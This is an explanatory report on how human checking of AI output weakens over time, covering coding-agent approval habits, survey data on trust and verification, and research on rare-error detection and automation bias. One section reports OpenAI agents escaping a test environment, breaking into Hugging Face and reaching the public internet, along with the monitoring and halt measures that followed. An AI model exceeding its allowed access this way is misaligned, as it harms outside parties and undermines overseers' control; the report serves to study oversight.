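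Both of Vaughan's cases were also disasters. Organisations that accept a fault and never suffer for it rarely attract an investigation, so her evidence cannot show how often acceptance ends badly.

An outsider could tell drift from learning by checking whether the organisation set its limit before the results came in. Say the office decides in January to restore full checking if an audit finds more than 60 undetected errors in a month, and in March the audit finds 90. If the office decides that 90 is acceptable because staff made mistakes too, instead of restoring the checks, it has changed the standard to fit the result. NASA fails this test for the O-rings because it widened the range of acceptable erosion after seeing each flight's damage.

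The test is imperfect, because a limit can be fixed and still be far too loose, and an office may have good reasons to revise one. For example, it may learn that a missing report costs less to put right than it had assumed. Such a revision needs new evidence about harm. A lack of complaints about the last 90 errors is not enough, because people may not have noticed them.

### How people supervise coding agents

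Records of how people use AI agents show more directly whether oversight loosens with familiarity. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked users by default to approve each action, though they could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

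Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concluded that users tend to stop reviewing each action as they gain experience, and instead step in when needed.

Interrupting an agent is in one respect weaker oversight than approving each action beforehand, since it happens after the agent has started work, which may be too late to save a deleted file. Experienced users' higher interruption rate does not show that they watch more closely, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing and so have less need to interrupt it.

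Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up on it. The figures do not include a detection rate, so they cannot show whether experienced users missed more errors.

Anthropic later published evidence that approvals had often become a habit. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. That figure proves little alone, since most requests were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

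In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans, replacing manual approval. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The company had spent months testing whether this was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In one experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%.

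This real-life case closely matches the third link in the suspected process, in which an organisation requires fewer human checks and justifies this by comparing AI with people. But Anthropic compared detection rates, which the claims manager ignores. If the experiment's results held in real work, about 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands would get through auto mode, compared with 864 under manual approval, so fewer human checks would mean fewer undetected errors.

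However, the human baseline in this comparison was low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A system can outperform tired users and still do worse than an attentive reviewer who sees only the riskiest commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

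Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change, since business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The company did not report whether it had set its criterion before seeing the results. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When incidents tighten the rules

OpenAI's response to a series of incidents in 2026 suggests that organisations do not always become more tolerant of known faults. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking abilities.

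OpenAI had decided in advance what it would have to do after such a finding. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

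OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It isolated risky work more strictly and extended monitoring to more training runs. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

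The new rule soon failed. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the public internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI did not redefine the breach as acceptable. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before work resumed on 1 October, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured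 safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of this kind.

By November OpenAI was training its models offline and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they cannot replace the earlier 30 minutes that staff have to decide.

OpenAI passes the test that NASA failed, at least for these decisions. It wrote down a threshold and an assumption before it had the results, and it stopped work when the results violated them. It also judged its models against those limits instead of asking whether people would have done better.

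It is less clear whether the new rules are strict enough. Forlini wrote in August that this was difficult to judge before OpenAI had published a full technical account of the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as models reached the framework's thresholds. The company presented this as a tightening, but rewriting the framework at that point also gives it an opportunity to move a limit that has become inconvenient.

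OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that by September lawmakers and technology experts were urging AI companies to slow down. But pressure is not the only explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had earlier paused staff access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure during limited internal use. It built new tests and monitoring before restoring some access.

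All these failures were new or alarming, and NASA also responded to such faults. It grounded the shuttle to repair a cracked fuel duct, which plainly threatened the vehicle, but kept flying with eroded O-rings because they had become familiar. A medical report missing from one summary in thousands is more like an eroded O-ring, so the claims office is unlikely to stop work over it.

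## What surveys say about trust, use and checking

The claims manager's reply is most persuasive to people who already believe that AI makes no more mistakes than humans do. Most Americans don't believe this about driving or medical advice, although fewer reject it than in 2023. Surveys also cover whether trust in AI has grown with its use and how often people say they check its answers.

### Belief that AI matches people

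Gallup (2026) and Bentley University asked 3,270 American adults between 4 and 11 May 2026 whether AI does certain tasks worse than people, about as well, or better. In May 2023, they asked 5,458 adults a similar question about nine tasks, as Marken and Nicola report in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*. The table combines 2023 figures from Tech.co with the changes that Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes.

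| Task | AI worse than people, 2023 | Change by 2026 | Implied share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending whom to hire | 69% | almost none | about 69% |
| Driving a car | 68% | down 7 points | about 61% |
| Giving medical advice | 62% | down 5 points | about 57% |

The share also fell by six points for financial advice. In all three areas where it fell, answers shifted mainly to "about as well", and the share who consider AI better than people hardly changed.

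Gallup adds that Americans still rate AI worse than people on every task it asked about in both years. For help with homework, this probably means only that more people answered "worse" than "better". In 2023, 40% thought AI was worse at it, 34% about as good and 26% better, and the share answering "better" has since risen to 29%. Gallup's statement evidently doesn't cover customising online content. In 2023, 38% thought AI did this better than people and 32% thought it did worse, according to MediaPost's *Consumers See AI Helping With Online Content, Shopping Advice*.

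The move towards "about as well" concerns how people think AI performs compared with humans, not whether they find its errors acceptable. It also doesn't show that executives' claims persuaded anyone, because AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which could also explain the shift. On driving, public opinion may lag behind the evidence. About six in ten Americans still say that AI drives worse than people, although the insurers' institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. But respondents may have been thinking of other companies' cars, or of roads where Waymo doesn't drive.

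American workers are slightly more likely to think AI can match other people at their jobs than to think it can match them at their own. In a June 2026 YouGov survey, 23% said AI could probably or definitely do their own job as well as they do, and 29% said the same of most other people's jobs.

### Trust in companies and trust in answers

Pollsters use "trust" for several different attitudes. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) covers a question asked with Gallup: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but up from 21% in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Over the same year, the share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

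Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, includes a similar question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% had little or no confidence, but over that period the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and those who lean Republican, and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic. Such a question must partly measure opinions about business and politics, because chatbots' answers did not become more accurate for one party and less accurate for the other.

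Someone can distrust a company with their data and still believe what its chatbot tells them about a claim form. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that people in 47 countries were more sceptical of AI's safety, security and effect on society than of its technical ability to give helpful output. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) uses another meaning of trust. The polling company Morning Consult asks whether people trust each AI brand to do the right thing.

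A question about accuracy is more relevant to checking. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% were not very or not at all confident.

Even this figure is weak evidence about the people who rely on AI, because it includes those who never use it. Of the Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% give distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). These distrustful non-users, who make up nearly a quarter of all adults, lower the national average for trust but have no chatbot answers to check.

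### Use has grown faster than trust

In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they use AI chatbots, compared with a third in 2024. The true growth may be larger, because the 2024 survey asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which would count someone who had tried one once, while the 2026 survey asked whether they "ever use" one, which seems stricter. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who have used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision about matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

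The best international evidence comes from Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, who surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study, but the university team conducted it independently.

Gillespie and colleagues could compare their results for 17 of the countries with a survey from late 2022. The share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, but their average trust in it for work fell from 4.5 to 4.3. Trust declined meaningfully in ten countries. In Brazil, the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56%. The researchers think employees had seen AI make things up and had adjusted their expectations, and they regard this adjustment as healthy.

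Yet in the later survey, employees who trusted AI more also used it more (a correlation of 0.46). Both findings could be true if, for example, the first people to use AI at work were enthusiasts and more doubtful colleagues joined them later. Average trust among users would then fall even though nobody had changed their mind, and the enthusiasts would still be the heaviest users. The surveys had different respondents, so their results cannot distinguish this explanation from a real loss of trust.

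Trust and use also vary widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports, from the Melbourne data, that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40–48% trusted it. The Index dates these figures to 2025, but nearly all the interviews took place before 2025 or in its first weeks.

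Online samples may exaggerate the contrast. The Nigerian respondents, for example, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall. Stanford HAI notes that other data in the same Index show AI adoption rising with a country's income, which is the opposite pattern.

High trust in a country doesn't necessarily mean that its employees check AI output less. Employees in emerging economies also reported more AI training and more support from their employers, both of which may encourage checking. Opinion of AI hasn't worsened everywhere, either. In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos, whose results the Index includes, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% in a year, although the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

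### How often people say they check

Several polls have included more direct questions about checking. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports the results of one that Morning Consult conducted in May 2026 for the network, a forum for government and industry whose gala that week had sponsors including Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) describes a poll by Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes one by Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators.

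| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who use AI | 42% at least sometimes relied on AI output without evaluating it, and another 24% did so rarely |
| Washington AI Network | 1,501 US adults | 15% always check answers against another source, and another 18% do so most of the time |
| CPA Practice Advisor | Over 1,000 US workers | 35% review AI output rarely or only occasionally |
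| Allwork.Space | Over 400 US engineers and students | Nearly nine in ten verify output before relying on it |

Much of the apparent inconsistency between these results comes from who answered and what the pollsters asked. Engineers, for example, may put people in danger if they get a calculation wrong, and have usually learned to check figures whatever their source. People can also truthfully say they verify AI output even if they don't do it every time.

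The Washington AI Network's figures are particularly easy to misread because its release doesn't make clear whether they refer to all adults or only to chatbot users. The organization describes the 15% as a share of Americans, but then concludes that fewer than a third of *users* check consistently. It also reports that a third of Americans have never used a chatbot, so if the percentages refer to all adults, the 33% who check always or most of the time are about half of users. Similarly, Gillespie and colleagues found that just over half of employees who use AI said they verify its accuracy most of the time or always.

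Among daily AI users, 34% told Morning Consult that they always check, a higher share than among users generally. But 58% of people who use AI several times a day had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults.

Heavy users may simply have had more chances to skip a check. Someone who acts on 20 answers a week, with a 95% chance of checking each one, has a 64% chance of leaving at least one unchecked (1 − 0.95²⁰). An equally careful person who acts on two answers a week has a 10% chance. The same problem affects the widely quoted finding that two in three employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it, because that figure includes people who rarely did so. As people use AI more, such figures will rise even if they check the same share of answers as before.

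An unchanged habit can still do more harm, however, because the number of unchecked answers grows with use.

News coverage can make checking seem rarer than these surveys suggest. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) says in its headline that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. The figures in the table don't support that claim about workers in general. They also can't show that checking has declined, because none comes with an earlier figure for the same question.

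Asking people whether AI needs oversight doesn't show how often they check its output. In a 2026 survey by Connext Global, only 17% of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work said it could run with minimal human involvement, according to HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*. Resume Now found in August that 97% of workers turn first to their own judgement or that of colleagues and managers, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Workplace Trust in AI*. Yet in Resume Now's April poll, a third of workers said they seldom reviewed AI output. The two Resume Now polls used different samples, but the same worker could easily give both answers.

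Self-reports are also a poor guide to how well people check. People may exaggerate their diligence to avoid looking careless, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that even their anonymous survey may understate careless use. A claims checker who glances at a summary and one who compares it with every page of the file could both say they always check it. The check may not even involve a person. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that some business leaders use one AI to check another. This helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

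### Reasons for weak checking besides trust

Trust does seem to make some difference to how critically employees use AI. Gillespie and colleagues modelled "critical engagement" with AI at work, which includes verifying its accuracy and considering its limitations. Employees who trusted AI more engaged less critically (a coefficient of −0.24), after allowing for differences in their knowledge of AI, their experience of its benefits and harms, and their employer's rules. Knowledge of AI was more strongly associated with critical engagement, in the opposite direction (0.41). Because people gave all their answers in one sitting, these associations don't show which came first. People who seldom check may also trust AI more because they find fewer of its errors.

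But a difference between individuals does not explain changes over time. If trust has stalled or fallen while use has grown, rising trust is unlikely to be a general cause of weak checking. Surveys offer some evidence for four other causes.

Convenience can lead people to use an AI they don't particularly trust. A 2026 poll by Gallup and Edward Jones, a company that sells financial advice, found that fewer than one in three Americans had some or a great deal of confidence in financial advice from AI, compared with 79% for human advisers (Semafor, *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows*, 2026). Yet among Generation Z adults who had looked for advice in the past year, about a quarter had used AI and only 14% a professional (Fortune, 2026). This may be because young people trust AI more than the average American does, but also because advisers are expensive.

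People may also skip checking because it is difficult, even if they think errors are common. In an AP-NORC survey, only 20% of Americans said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People who use AI to save time also have little reason to spend that time looking up its sources.

When little depends on an answer, not checking it may be sensible rather than a sign of overreliance. Americans are most comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks, such as proofreading and searching online, and less comfortable with it making diagnoses or doing their taxes, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. Many answers therefore probably go unchecked because the stakes are low.

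Washington AI Network reports that in one week of May 2026, 28% of American adults asked a chatbot about a symptom or medication, and 21% asked one about money or taxes. About a quarter of adults acted on an AI answer without checking it that week, but the release doesn't show how many of those answers concerned health. Some people who looked up a symptom may have then called a doctor, and some of the unchecked answers may have been about minor matters such as recipes.

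**Workplace expectations** have more direct support. Almost half of the employees surveyed by the Melbourne team worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use, such as relying on output they had not evaluated or putting in less effort (a correlation of 0.31). Strain accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use, and the correlation does not show which came first. *AI at Work, Quantified* describes a Gallup poll in which employees were most likely to use AI when it fitted the way they worked and their employer supported it.

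Written rules may have less effect. Gillespie and colleagues found that 67% of AI-using employees whose organisation had banned generative AI had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Organisations may have introduced bans because staff were already doing this, so the bans may not have caused the higher rate. But a claims office can't assume that staff follow its checking rule just because the rule exists.

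**Habit** is the hardest explanation to test with a questionnaire. About half of employees in the Melbourne study at least sometimes relied on AI to do a task instead of learning to do it themselves, and 43% had at least sometimes felt unable to finish their work without it. These answers show dependence, but they don't show that people check less as they get used to AI. Daily users more often said they always check, which seems to be evidence against that. However, people who stop checking out of habit may not notice that they have stopped. Records of what users approve, such as Anthropic's for its coding agent, are better evidence of habit than people's memories.

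Among the explanations for weak checking that don't depend on trust, convenience and workplace pressure currently have the most support. Treating AI mistakes as no worse than human ones could add to that pressure without making anyone trust AI more, so polls that measure only trust would miss the effect. For example, a claims checker who hears her manager excuse the AI's mistakes may trust its summaries as little as before, but conclude that nobody will blame her for approving them quickly.

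Repeated surveys of different people cannot show whether treating AI mistakes as no worse than human mistakes leads to overreliance. Researchers would have to follow one group of people who check an AI's work and ask them repeatedly what they think of the AI, what they believe their manager will excuse, and whether they have heard that people make mistakes too. They could then compare the answers with records of which files the checkers opened.

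## What happens to human checking as errors become rarer

A claims office can end up with more undetected errors after its AI improves. Suppose a new version gets 1% of summaries wrong instead of 2%. In 10,000 summaries, the old version made 200 errors and the checker caught 80% of them, so 40 got through. The new version makes 100 errors, but if the checker catches only 50% of them, 50 get through.

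As before, the office's own records would hide the problem, because the checker would find 50 errors a month instead of 160.

### How far detection can fall

Let e₁ and d₁ be the old error rate and detection rate, and e₂ and d₂ the new ones. If the number of summaries stays the same, more errors get through when

e₂ × (1 − d₂) > e₁ × (1 − d₁)

Solving for the new detection rate gives

d₂ < 1 − (e₁ ÷ e₂) × (1 − d₁)

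For the claims office, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × 0.2, so the break-even detection rate is 60%. When the error rate halves, the share of errors the checker misses can double, from 20% to 40%, before the office loses the whole benefit.

| New error rate | Detection rate needed to keep undetected errors at 40 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 73% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 0% |

If the AI improves enough, the office will be better off than before even if it approves every summary unread. This would be true of an AI that gets fewer than 0.4% of summaries wrong, because it would make fewer than 40 errors in total. An office that checked badly to begin with also has little to lose. If its checker had caught only 30% of the old version's errors, 140 would have got through, which is more than the new version makes. The danger is greatest when the office had been checking well and the AI improves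 only moderately.

These thresholds assume that the missed errors are no more harmful than before and that the volume of work stays the same.

### Searching for rare things

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rarely there, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

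Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a standard explanation of this effect. When people expect to find nothing, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

The second part has a lot of support. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare (a standardised shift of 1.80, where 0.8 usually counts as large), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

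These experiments don't show how much detection would fall in the claims office. Most compared sets in which about half the images contained a target with sets in which 2–5% did. A fall from 2% to 1% is a much smaller change, and few researchers have studied targets rarer than 1%.

One exception used data from a game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that some signs of breast cancer are as rare as those items, although about one mammogram in 200 shows cancer. The claims checker may face the same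 difficulty if the AI gets dates wrong fairly often but invents a medical report only once in a thousand summaries.

Professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But the effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss a larger share of the rare lesions than of the common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

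The effect may also be smaller in an office than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find leads them to expect nothing. Claims checkers rarely get such feedback. Without it, people who sort items into categories can even shift the other way and start to include milder cases. A checker who rarely finds a real error might likewise start to query awkward wording.

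### When flagging less is sensible

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, explains why a checker can query fewer summaries when errors are rare without being careless.

Imagine that each summary leaves the checker with some degree of suspicion. Wrong summaries arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Wherever she sets her threshold, she will miss some errors and query some correct work. Total costs are lowest if she queries a summary whenever

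likelihood ratio > (correct summaries ÷ wrong summaries) × (cost of a needless query ÷ cost of a missed error)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely she is to feel that suspicious about a wrong summary than about a correct one. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the number of correct summaries for each wrong one rises from 49 to 99, so she should require a likelihood ratio about twice as high before querying a summary.

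Suppose suspicion follows a normal distribution in both groups, with averages two standard deviations apart. A missed error costs £500 and a needless query costs £14 of staff time. For 10,000 summaries, the best threshold gives these results:

| | 2% of summaries wrong | 1% of summaries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 69% |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 31 |
| Correct summaries queried | about 1,210 | about 650 |

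A sensible reduction in checking therefore explains 11 of the 30 points by which detection fell, from 80% to 50%. The other 19 points must have another cause, such as inattention, which leaves 19 more errors undetected.

The result changes if wrong summaries are harder to recognise. If the averages are only one standard deviation apart, and costs again make 80% the best detection rate at first, the best rate drops to about 55% when errors halve. Undetected errors then rise from 40 to about 44, but the office saves more by making fewer needless queries than it loses to the extra errors. So a rise in undetected errors does not by itself prove that anyone has stopped paying attention.

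The calculation depends on whose interests the checker considers. A needless query annoys her colleagues and slows her down, while a missed error mostly hurts a claimant she never meets. The threshold for raising a query that suits her may therefore be far too high for claimants.

People may also respond too little to an AI's reliability. Anthis and colleagues offered $0.50 if the AI tool succeeded, so the chance to use a tool that works 90% of the time was worth about $0.45, and one that works half the time about $0.25. Yet average bids differed by only six cents between people who had seen the tool fail in one of ten examples and people who had seen it fail in five. Ten examples are a small sample, so some caution was reasonable, but this is evidence against the idea that people rush to rely on an AI as soon as its errors become rarer.

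### Lapses of attention

Attention can also fade over a long session. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they noticed fewer after the first half hour. Psychologists call this a loss of vigilance.

This loss of vigilance may matter less for someone who reads documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as a claims summary does. Kunar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that professionals who read real mammograms may not lose vigilance this way, perhaps because they care about finding cancer.

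In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In most of the statistical models, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and rarity together.

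Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering is the whole explanation, because some competing models fitted almost as well. In their data, people searching for rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only on displays that contained a target, even though they couldn't have known beforehand which displays those were. Perhaps finding the target made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating. If so, mind wandering caused fewer misses than the experiment suggests.

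A claims office could look for signs of either cause in its records. A checker who wants stronger evidence will miss more errors but query fewer correct summaries. In the letter experiment, mind wandering led to more misses and more false alarms. But a checker who approves files without reading them will also query fewer correct summaries, so a drop in queries could mean either good judgement or no checking.

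### When the AI's answer comes first

People in the search experiments had only an image to look at, but the claims checker starts with a finished summary, which may affect what she notices.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People answered either alone or with help from an AI. The researchers then put the answers in groups of three and took the most common answer in each group.

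Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, wrote that people caught 36.7% of an AI's mistakes without AI help and 20.6% with it, while their overall accuracy barely changed. The paper contains the same figures, but the people working without AI answered the questions themselves rather than checking an AI's answers. These groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong.

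| | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong, alone | Right where the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62.5% | – | – |
| Sonnet offered up to three possible answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Google's Gemini split the question into parts and suggested answers | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people did better on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. But they disagreed with the model less often whether it was right or wrong, and their losses on the questions it got wrong nearly cancelled out these gains.

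Giving people several answers to choose from did not solve the problem. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on its list was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about deceptive AI and 16% in one about emotional intelligence. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answers that Sonnet ranked first also seemed best to them.

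For Sonnet's form of help, the gain and the loss balance when the model is wrong on about 31% of questions, and it was wrong on about 35%. If the two effects stayed the same size, help from a more reliable model would make people's answers more accurate overall, even though they caught fewer of its errors. That would be useful if people gave the final answers. A claims office that already has the AI's correct summaries benefits less when a checker agrees with them, though it would have fewer needless queries to handle.

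Illingworth presents the result as an effect of AI help, but Shi and colleagues describe the comparison between people with and without AI help as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that models often got wrong, so the study concerns what people do with an AI's suggestions and can't show what happens as errors become rare.

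### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone checking a summary can approve it, correct it, or admit uncertainty and ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice discourages people from admitting uncertainty, in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could skip any of them. Some could consult an AI, but the researchers had chosen details that it almost always got wrong.

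In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also paid half the participants for accuracy. These participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
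|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, participants rated their confidence | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Optional advice, no confidence ratings | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Advice appeared automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. They also asked for advice less when it was optional. In the experiment without confidence ratings, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They declined somewhat more often in that experiment and in the one with automatic advice. But payment never brought them close to the people without AI.

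At the rates in the experiment without confidence ratings, people with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions through their choices, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. Among unpaid participants who rated their confidence, the average was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it, although those with AI gave about a third as many correct answers.

A claims checker might likewise approve a doubtful summary when, without one, she would have referred the claim to a colleague. But she can open the claimant's file, whereas the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up. They also acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right, and answering would often be the better choice.

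### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Two randomised trials tested whether expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer randomly chose the consultations in which the doctor saw an AI's suggestions.

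The AI helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. Doctors matched it even without seeing it because they and the AI often made the same mistake independently.

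More than two-thirds of the apparent deference would probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 points may reflect overreliance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The other trial found a clearer effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) compared AI-trained doctors who received only correct recommendations from a language model with those who received some wrong ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% and the others scored 14 percentage points lower, with a gap of 18.3 points for the diagnosis they ranked first.

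The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to make wrong advice harmless. AI-Rx goes further, attributing the drop to "AI exposure" and concluding that training doesn't overcome automation bias, but the trial supports neither claim. Both groups received AI advice, so the drop reflects errors in that advice, and part of the gap may come from losing the benefit of correct advice. Both groups had also been trained, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

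### Code that looks fine

Many errors at work come without warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a basic automatic test in two others, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the remaining two. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the automatic test covered only basic functions.

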